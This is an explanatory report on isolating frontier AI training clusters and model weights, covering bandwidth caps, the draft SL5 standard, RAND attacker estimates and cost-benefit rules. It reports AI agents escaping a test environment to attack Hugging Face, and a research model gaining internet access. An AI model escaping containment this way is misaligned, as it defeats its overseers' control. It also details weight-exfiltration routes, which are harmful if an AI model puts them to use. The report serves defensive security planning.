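3. The accelerator blocks the server from part of its memory and decrypts the weights there.
4. It encrypts any data it returns before it lets the server read that memory again.

Accelerators would also encrypt the data they send one another, so tapping the cables between them would yield nothing useful. A chip could erase its secrets if someone tampered with it.

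An attacker might still misuse approved software by running individually harmless operations in an order that copies data out. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Engineers could instead merge many small operations into larger programs and check each program as a whole. This would not require the chipmaker's help but could make the software more complicated.

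Current chips have only some of these features. *Open Questions*, part of the June 2026 revision of the draft SL5 standard, still lists as unresolved whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Taking idle weights offline

During training, developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, and they keep older models they no longer use. Each copy on the network gives a thief another target. A company can move the idle copies to encrypted drives, disconnect the drives and lock them in a safe.

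Keeping rarely used copies offline is one of the cheapest measures available. Suppose a company has 200 saved copies of one terabyte each and regularly uses five. The other 195 would fit on ten 20-terabyte drives. A second set in another building, in case of fire, would bring the total to 20 drives, or $10,000 at $500 each. Reading one copy back at 250 megabytes per second would take a little over an hour.

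A drive is easy to carry away, so the company should keep the decryption keys somewhere else. It also needs to test the drives periodically, because they can fail in storage. Offline storage doesn't protect the models in daily use, which are often the most valuable, but a thief who broke into their network would no longer find years of earlier work there.

### Working out a bandwidth cap

A bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave the area that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it would hold even if an attacker controlled the software and nobody noticed. For one terabyte to take a year to leave, the cap must be:

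8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second

That is 254 kbit/s, far slower than a home internet connection. At four bytes per token, it can still carry about 7,900 tokens per second, or 685 million a day. A company with 1,000 researchers could send each of them 685,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of five novels.

A public service needs to send out much more data. A model that gives 100 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, sends out 400 gigabytes a day, about 146 times what the cap allows. A cap high enough for that traffic would let a terabyte out in two and a half days.

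A thief who wanted to stay hidden would have to leave room for normal traffic, because crowding it out would delay or block customers' answers and somebody would probably notice. If those answers used 80 percent of the higher limit, the theft would take at least 12.5 days. A company should therefore set the limit only slightly above its busiest normal traffic.

A thief could compress the file to half its size by rounding each weight from eight bits to four. The model would lose some accuracy, but the theft would take six months instead of a year. If the area also had four exits, each with its own 254 kbit/s cap, using them all would cut the time to about six and a half weeks. To restore the full year, the company would have to limit the four exits to a combined 127 kbit/s, which would still give each of the 1,000 researchers about 340,000 tokens a day.

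*Prevent Exfiltration*, the section of the June revision that covers the cap, suggests ways to send less. A model could keep its step-by-step reasoning inside and send only the answer, which would cut traffic by 95 percent if it wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a 500-token answer. It could also send a short experiment plan and leave a less capable model outside to write the code.

No practical bandwidth cap protects small secrets. At 254 kbit/s, an attacker can send out a 256-bit encryption key in about a thousandth of a second and a 50-kilobyte document in 1.6 seconds. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that a valuable research secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to protect than weights. A rival could use such a secret to speed up its own research or to plan better-informed sabotage.

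Small models are also exposed, because an attacker could extract one gigabyte of weights, perhaps an add-on that adapts a public model to a special task, in under nine hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the protected models are much larger than the output that needs to leave. They would add monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden data.

### Two zones in the draft SL5 standard

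The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft covers only preparations that take years, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The June revision has 43 controls in ten groups. Its *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the March design, in which an isolated network contains one or more Weight Enclaves:

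| | Wider isolated network | Weight Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Several data centres and offices | One building |
| Main work | Writing code and running experiments | Training and running protected models, and studying how they work inside |
| Software | Can run code without full human review in confined machines | Tested and signed code only |
| Outgoing data | Encrypted links to the network's other sites | A hardware cap, with encrypted drives for larger transfers |

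A researcher cannot type a command into an enclave and see the result, because the draft bans interactive coding there. Someone must test and digitally sign all code before the accelerators will run it, even the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. If 100 researchers each submitted five changes a day and each change took half an hour to clear, they would wait a total of 250 hours a day. They could do other work in the meantime and try many ideas in the wider network first.

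Rooms with a network route to the protected information could have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and could have windows only where safety codes require them. People would enter through a pair of interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following an authorised person in. The enclaves' shielded racks would weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

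The company's own security chief could accredit these rooms without a government sponsor, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this would give meaningful assurance. An executive under pressure to open a data centre may be more willing than an outside official to overlook a fault.

Each link between sites would have two encryption devices from different suppliers, and both would have to meet a US government standard. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The two suppliers may also use the same algorithm, so a single weakness could affect both devices. This matters more now because Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some current cryptography.

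The draft requires physically protected cabling for all enclave traffic that leaves the secured area, while SCIFs need it only for unencrypted data. An attacker would therefore have to get past the physical protection before trying to break the encryption.

Isolation could cost a company much more in lost sales than in equipment. Nothing on the isolated network is open to the public, so the company could not sell online access to a model that it kept only there. It could still sell access to a weaker model from an ordinary data centre, because each company decides which models need SL5 protection. In 2025 Thiergart considered it an open question whether anyone could keep running models at SL5, though the draft allows a company to do so for its own use.

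The US government is also working on a standard. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST has published a first draft on the subject. The draft analyses threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations.

### Training one model at several sites

A company may want to spread a training run over several sites because no single site has enough electricity. The draft standard makes this very difficult because it bars enclaves in different buildings from connecting directly over a network and requires any data too large for the cap to travel on encrypted drives.

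During training, each group of chips calculates how the weights should change, and the groups then combine their results. If a model has one trillion parameters and each change takes 16 bits, one full exchange is two terabytes. Sending that through a 254 kbit/s cap would take two years.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates once a day by courier during reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. At 500 megabytes per second, copying two terabytes to a disk takes 67 minutes, and reading it at the other end takes another 67. If the sites are three hours apart by road, each delivery would take more than five hours. If the groups would normally combine their results once a minute, one daily delivery would replace 1,440 exchanges. Training might work under those conditions only with a very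 different method, or not at all.

A fast encrypted link would solve the speed problem but remove most of the cap's protection. Sending two terabytes every minute takes about 267 gigabits per second, and at that speed an attacker who controlled the equipment at one end could receive a terabyte of weights in 30 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether any long-distance link can be safe enough against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. Until someone settles that, a company that follows the draft would need one site large enough for the whole training run.

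### What AI companies do now

No leading developer has publicly described a complete isolated network for frontier training. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, based on her contact with the companies, that most of them were between SL2 and SL3.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth that month. It said that unusually heavy outgoing traffic could reveal a theft in progress, which its systems could then block. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It has not published the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

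The bandwidth controls were among more than 100 controls aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. Anthropic excluded from their scope state hackers who target the company specifically and insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. It wrote that it might eventually have to confine weights to air-gapped networks, and that the bandwidth controls were a step towards that.

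In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and run its own work in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it did not concentrate on matching physical security. It now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

The roadmap does not include the results of those productivity tests. The results would be more useful than any existing estimate of how much isolation slows AI research, because they come from a frontier developer doing its own work.

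OpenAI tightened its networks after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason: early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights and separated riskier work from the internet. The company was also investing in tests in which models continually attack these barriers.

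These changes came with delays. SecurityWeek reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run. The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, a 10 Gbit/s connection could carry about 44 gigabytes, while a 254 kbit/s cap would allow only 1.1 megabytes, so a fast shutdown works much better with a cap.

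The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends protection based on RAND's security levels for models that reach certain capabilities. The recommendation sets a security target without committing to a particular kind of isolation.

A company also has to check that its barriers work, because in 2026 some test environments that developers believed were isolated had internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one of them.

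An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 gave some evidence about separating model weights from ordinary office systems. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

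The weights were evidently not easy to reach from the business systems, which is what separation should achieve. But the incident was a weak test of that separation, because there is no public evidence that Cathedral's agents tried to reach the weights, and a state agency could spend years looking for a route that they did not find in 12 hours. Salary records and internal messages could also help such an agency find an employee to recruit.

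## When is isolation worth it for AI training and stored weights?

Isolation is clearly worth it for weights that nobody is using, because it costs little and delays almost no work. Isolating a training cluster is worth it only if it makes theft much less likely without slowing research much. A company cannot fully isolate weights it uses to serve the public, and an air gap around the weights does little to protect the ideas in researchers' heads. Experts disagree about whether AI companies should isolate their training now, prepare to do it later, or not try.

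### A break-even rule

Isolation pays for itself when:

yearly fall in the chance of theft × loss from theft > yearly building cost + value of delayed work

Suppose that losing a frontier model's weights would cost a company $50 billion, that its research is worth $20 billion a year, and that secure buildings cost $0.2 billion a year (for example, $1 billion spread over five years). If isolation slows research by 10 percent, the delayed work costs $2 billion a year, which brings the total to $2.2 billion. Isolation is then worth it only if it lowers the annual chance of theft by at least 4.4 percentage points (2.2 ÷ 50). At a 30 percent slowdown, the total is $6.2 billion and the chance must fall by at least 12.4 points. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable estimate of the loss or the slowdown.

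In this example, the slowdown affects the threshold much more than the cost of the buildings does. Doubling the building cost raises the threshold from 4.4 points to 4.8, while doubling the slowdown raises it to 8.4. The building cost would matter more if it reached the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo expects for full-scale SL5 sites. If the buildings cost $20 billion spread over ten years, the threshold with a 10 percent slowdown would be 8 points.

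Isolation can at most eliminate the risk of theft, so a company that puts its present risk at 3 percent a year can reduce it by at most 3 percentage points. In this example, that would not justify a 10 percent slowdown.

The same rule gives very different answers for different assets:

| Asset | Assumed yearly cost of isolation | Assumed loss from theft | Fall needed in the annual chance of theft |
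|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model, idle copy kept offline | $5 million | $50 billion | 0.01 points |
| Two-year-old model, kept offline | $5 million | $6.25 billion | 0.08 points |
| Training cluster, 10 percent slowdown | $2.2 billion | $50 billion | 4.4 points |
| Training cluster, 30 percent slowdown | $6.2 billion | $50 billion | 12.4 points |
| Weights serving customers, $20 billion of lost profit | $20.2 billion | $50 billion | 40.4 points |
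| Research offices, 30 percent slowdown | $6.2 billion | $20 billion | 31 points |

### How likely are attackers to cross an air gap?

RAND used a scale from 1 to 5 to score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points. The table converts some of these scores to percentages.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
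|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Find and exploit a new software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribe an employee or win their cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Compromise equipment or services the company uses | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
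| Read leaked signals | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

An air gap seems to help most against criminal groups and routine state operations (OC3 and OC4). These attackers can usually find a software flaw to exploit, but they probably can't reach an isolated network in a single attempt. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5) probably can do so. An air gap does little to stop an employee from accepting a bribe, although the employee would then have to carry the weights out.

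The rows are not fully comparable. For most methods, RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security, but for the air-gap row it assumed the air gap already existed. Leading AI companies are better protected than that average company, so isolation would improve their security by less than the table suggests. RAND also counted an operation as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained.

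But an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of reaching the network, three independent attempts have a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though they have many other targets.

Some attackers may be able to use a connection that someone else has made. Many of the US government's secret networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on such networks, though it is unclear whether that figure was for each network or for all of them. An attacker could also deliberately break an important service and hope that staff connect an outside device to fix it. RAND's proposals for SL5 therefore forbid such connections even when a critical system is down, a burden that is easily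 left out of estimates of lost working time.

### From attackers to an annual risk

RAND's percentages apply only once an attack is under way, so the break-even rule must also include the chance that someone attacks. The next table uses assumed figures for a well-protected AI company. An attack counts as successful if the attacker steals the weights.

| Attacker | Chance of a serious attempt each year | Success without isolation | Success with isolation | Fall in annual chance |
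|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 points |
| OC3 | 50% | 5% | 1% | 2 points |
| OC4 | 20% | 40% | 15% | 5 points |
| OC5 | 10% | 80% | 60% | 2 points |

On these assumptions, isolation would cut the annual chance of at least one theft by about 8 points, from 17.6 percent to 9.3 percent. That would justify a 10 percent slowdown but not a 30 percent one. More than half of the benefit comes from preventing thefts by OC4 attackers. A company that worried only about OC5 attackers would reduce its risk by 2 points, too little to justify either slowdown unless the loss from a theft were much larger than $50 billion.

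The experts RAND interviewed disagreed deeply about whether systems can be defended against the most capable attackers (OC5). Some thought that SL3, which does not include an air gap, would be enough to stop anyone. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. On either view, isolation adds little protection against OC5, because SL3 is already enough or because the attackers would get through anyway. Isolation is worth most to people who think that top states can break into connected systems but would often fail against isolated ones.

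Published cases cannot settle this. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND's estimates also leave out sabotage, so a company that fears it would need to estimate that risk separately and add it to the left side of the rule.

### Idle weights

Storing an idle copy of the weights offline would be worth the assumed $5 million a year if it lowered the annual chance of theft by at least one in 10,000. That threshold is so low that a company does not need to know its risk precisely. Most of the money would go to guards, staff and a secure storage site, since the drives themselves cost only thousands of dollars.

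The risk from neglected copies is probably much higher than that. RAND gives OC4 attackers more than an 80 percent chance of making progress through additional, less secure copies of sensitive data at an average technology company. Such copies include forgotten backups and training checkpoints. RAND cites Uber, where attackers exploited backups of user data kept in a less secure environment. A company should start by listing every copy of its weights and deleting those it does not need, because locking one copy in a safe achieves little if another is still on a server.

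Old weights also lose value. Sytsma argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research know-how, reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance with language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, reproducing a model after two years takes an eighth of the original computing power. If the loss from theft fell in proportion, it would drop from $50 billion to $6.25 billion, which would still easily justify offline storage.

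For a training cluster, the same trend is a reason to isolate only the newest models. A company that keeps an old model under strict isolation still faces the delays this causes, even after rivals can build a similar model themselves.

### Training clusters

The decision is much closer for a training cluster, because isolation slows the researchers who use it. A company should also compare isolation with the best cheaper defence. Suppose a bandwidth cap, two-person approval and tighter access rules have already cut the annual chance of theft from 17.6 percent to 11 percent, and a full air gap would cut it to 9.3 percent. That further reduction of 1.7 percentage points is too small to justify even a 10 percent slowdown.

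Experts disagree about how much these cheaper defences achieve. Some told RAND that limits on output were an incredibly useful way to prevent theft and would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. Some also thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical. A company that is confident in these defences has less reason to build an air gap.

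Isolation is more attractive for a company close to automating its own AI research, the kind that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

### Weights that serve customers

A public AI service receives questions from the internet and sends back answers, so the machines that hold its weights need some route to the outside. RAND's proposals for SL5 require a completely isolated network for weights "except for production use", which means running the model for customers. In 2024 RAND judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

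Taking the service offline would be far too expensive. A company that earns $20 billion a year in profit from online access would lose all of it, so isolation would have to cut the annual chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points to pay for itself. That is possible only if the chance is already above 40%, and few companies would stay online if they thought their risk was that high.

Such a company can instead restrict what passes through the connection. RAND recommends developing a device similar to a hardware security module, which is tamper-resistant and uses a secret key without revealing it. The AI version would presumably hold the weights, accept questions and return answers, but have no function for copying the weights out. RAND wrote in 2024 that organisations needed more research and development before they could serve customers at SL5.

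Even with a perfect device of this kind, someone could still copy a model by using its answers. In distillation, an attacker asks a model a large number of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. RAND estimates that an OC5 attacker has a 40 to 60 percent chance of making progress this way. Attackers may also be able to calculate some weights from the answers. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access, but RAND's experts disagreed about theft by this method, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Keeping a model off the internet prevents outsiders from trying either method.

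### AI models on classified networks

Governments already run commercial AI models on isolated networks. In May 2024 Microsoft deployed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies to use in analysing top-secret information. Manson (2024) reported that a Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to operate fully separated from the internet.

By August 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was running on a classified network at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). It ran on Venado, then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. The laboratory had announced in January that it would install OpenAI's models, move the machine to the classified network and share it with two other laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for the three laboratories, said the purpose was to speed up national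 security research.

These projects are good evidence that a finished model can be useful without the internet when its users are on the same isolated network. The Los Alamos project took only about seven months from announcement to use, although the laboratory already had the supercomputer and the classified network. Neither project trained a frontier model, so neither is evidence of how much isolation slows AI research.

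Both projects were also meant to protect the users' secrets. OpenAI was selling online access to o3 at the same time, so a thief who wanted the weights could have attacked the data centres that served the public instead of Los Alamos. Installing a model at a customer's site creates another copy to guard, and a stolen copy is just as useful wherever it came from.

The case for isolated AI often rests on these users' needs. *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), calls air-gapped AI a strategic necessity because of concerns about the security, privacy and control of the data that people give to online models. Those concerns are a good reason for an intelligence agency to isolate the models it uses, but they don't help an AI company decide whether to isolate its own training.

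### Research offices and know-how

An air gap around the weights leaves most of a company's research methods outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are simple enough to explain in a casual conversation. The researchers conclude that isolating such knowledge completely is extremely difficult and "possibly even infeasible".

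Stealing weights gives a thief a working model immediately, while stealing a better training method can improve every model they train afterwards, if they have enough chips, data and skilled engineers. Someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them, and a rival that learns the methods may be able to build a similar model without stealing the weights. Isolating the weights therefore prevents a smaller loss if the methods leak easily.

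Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts to define five levels of protection for know-how, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The first two levels use ordinary good practice, such as training staff, encrypting disks and telling people only what they need to know. The third adds formal compartments, insider monitoring and a ban on personal devices for AI research, and begins to slow work noticeably.

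The top two levels would restrict how researchers work and live. At the fourth, companies would use air-gapped networks for sensitive work, restrict international travel, require staff to report relationships, and review what they publish. At the fifth, staff could not work remotely on the protected ideas, and the company might also need to house researchers on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this rule is especially hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

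If these rules slowed research by 30 percent and a leak would cost $20 billion, the rules would have to lower the annual chance of a leak by 31 percentage points to be worth it. The experts considered human sources the most serious threat, including employees who reveal secrets by accident, and an air gap does not stop people from talking. So isolating every research office is unlikely to be worth it. A company could isolate a few small teams working on its most valuable ideas and use the first two levels everywhere else.

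The experts largely agreed that strict protection was necessary against the most capable states and very costly. They disagreed about whether it was worth the cost for a particular company. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded, compartmented rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether such rooms were worth the money.

A company's own AI tools can also undermine these compartments. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code might show one team's secret method to someone on another team. An air gap would keep the assistant from sending the method outside the company, but not from revealing it to a dishonest employee.

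### Should AI companies isolate their training now?

Nevo wants the United States to build the tools and facilities for SL5 now, even if it doesn't use them immediately. He argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress, and that the country would be years from adequate security if it suddenly needed to protect its AI systems from hostile states. Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to start preparing now. They would let a company adopt fewer of the government's rules for secure rooms if it needs to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, not sabotage or the theft of research ideas.

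Preparing to isolate costs less than isolating, but it still has to be worth the money. Suppose preparation costs $1 billion and lets a company isolate its training in six months instead of two years, and there is a 20 percent chance the company will need to. If isolation lowers the risk of theft by 8 percentage points, each year of it prevents an expected $4 billion of losses and costs $2 billion in delayed work. The extra year and a half of isolation is then worth $3 billion, or $0.6 billion given the 20 percent chance of needing it, which is less than the preparation costs. If the loss from theft had grown from $50 billion to $200 billion by then, the expected benefit would be $4.2 billion. The case for preparing now therefore depends on future models being much more valuable, or more dangerous if stolen, than today's.

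Some sceptics think AI companies will never accept real isolation, because the restrictions needed to stop the most capable states would come close to shutting a company down. They expect companies to adopt something weaker and call it sufficient. Nevo's own evidence partly supports this view. He noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for comparable models. Anthropic's tests of isolated environments in 2026 suggest that at least one company takes the idea seriously, but they don't show that it will accept a full air gap.

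Other people worry that isolation would slow research enough to lose the lead it is meant to protect. A 10 percent slowdown loses 5.2 weeks a year. If a theft would wipe out the six-month (26-week) lead assumed in *AI 2027*, isolation would need to cut the annual chance of theft by about 20 percentage points (5.2 ÷ 26) to preserve more of the lead than it loses. At a 30 percent slowdown, it would need to cut the chance by 60 points. These thresholds are much higher than the ones in dollars, so people who care mostly about staying ahead have good reason to reject isolation unless it barely slows research. The argument is weaker if rivals have to isolate their own training too.

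The company's calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. If a theft would cost the company $50 billion and the public another $150 billion, and isolation slows the company's work by 10 percent, then isolation is worth it for society if it cuts the annual chance of theft by at least 1.1 percentage points, but the company needs a cut of at least 4.4 points. If isolation would cut the chance by 3 points, the company would rationally refuse it, even though society would benefit.

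A government could close that gap by paying part of the cost or by making isolation compulsory. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require companies to adopt SL5 protections, reward them for doing so or leave the choice to them. As of December 2026, no law or international accord appears to require AI companies to isolate their training clusters or weights. The draft SL5 standard is voluntary, and NIST's work on data centre security is still in first draft.
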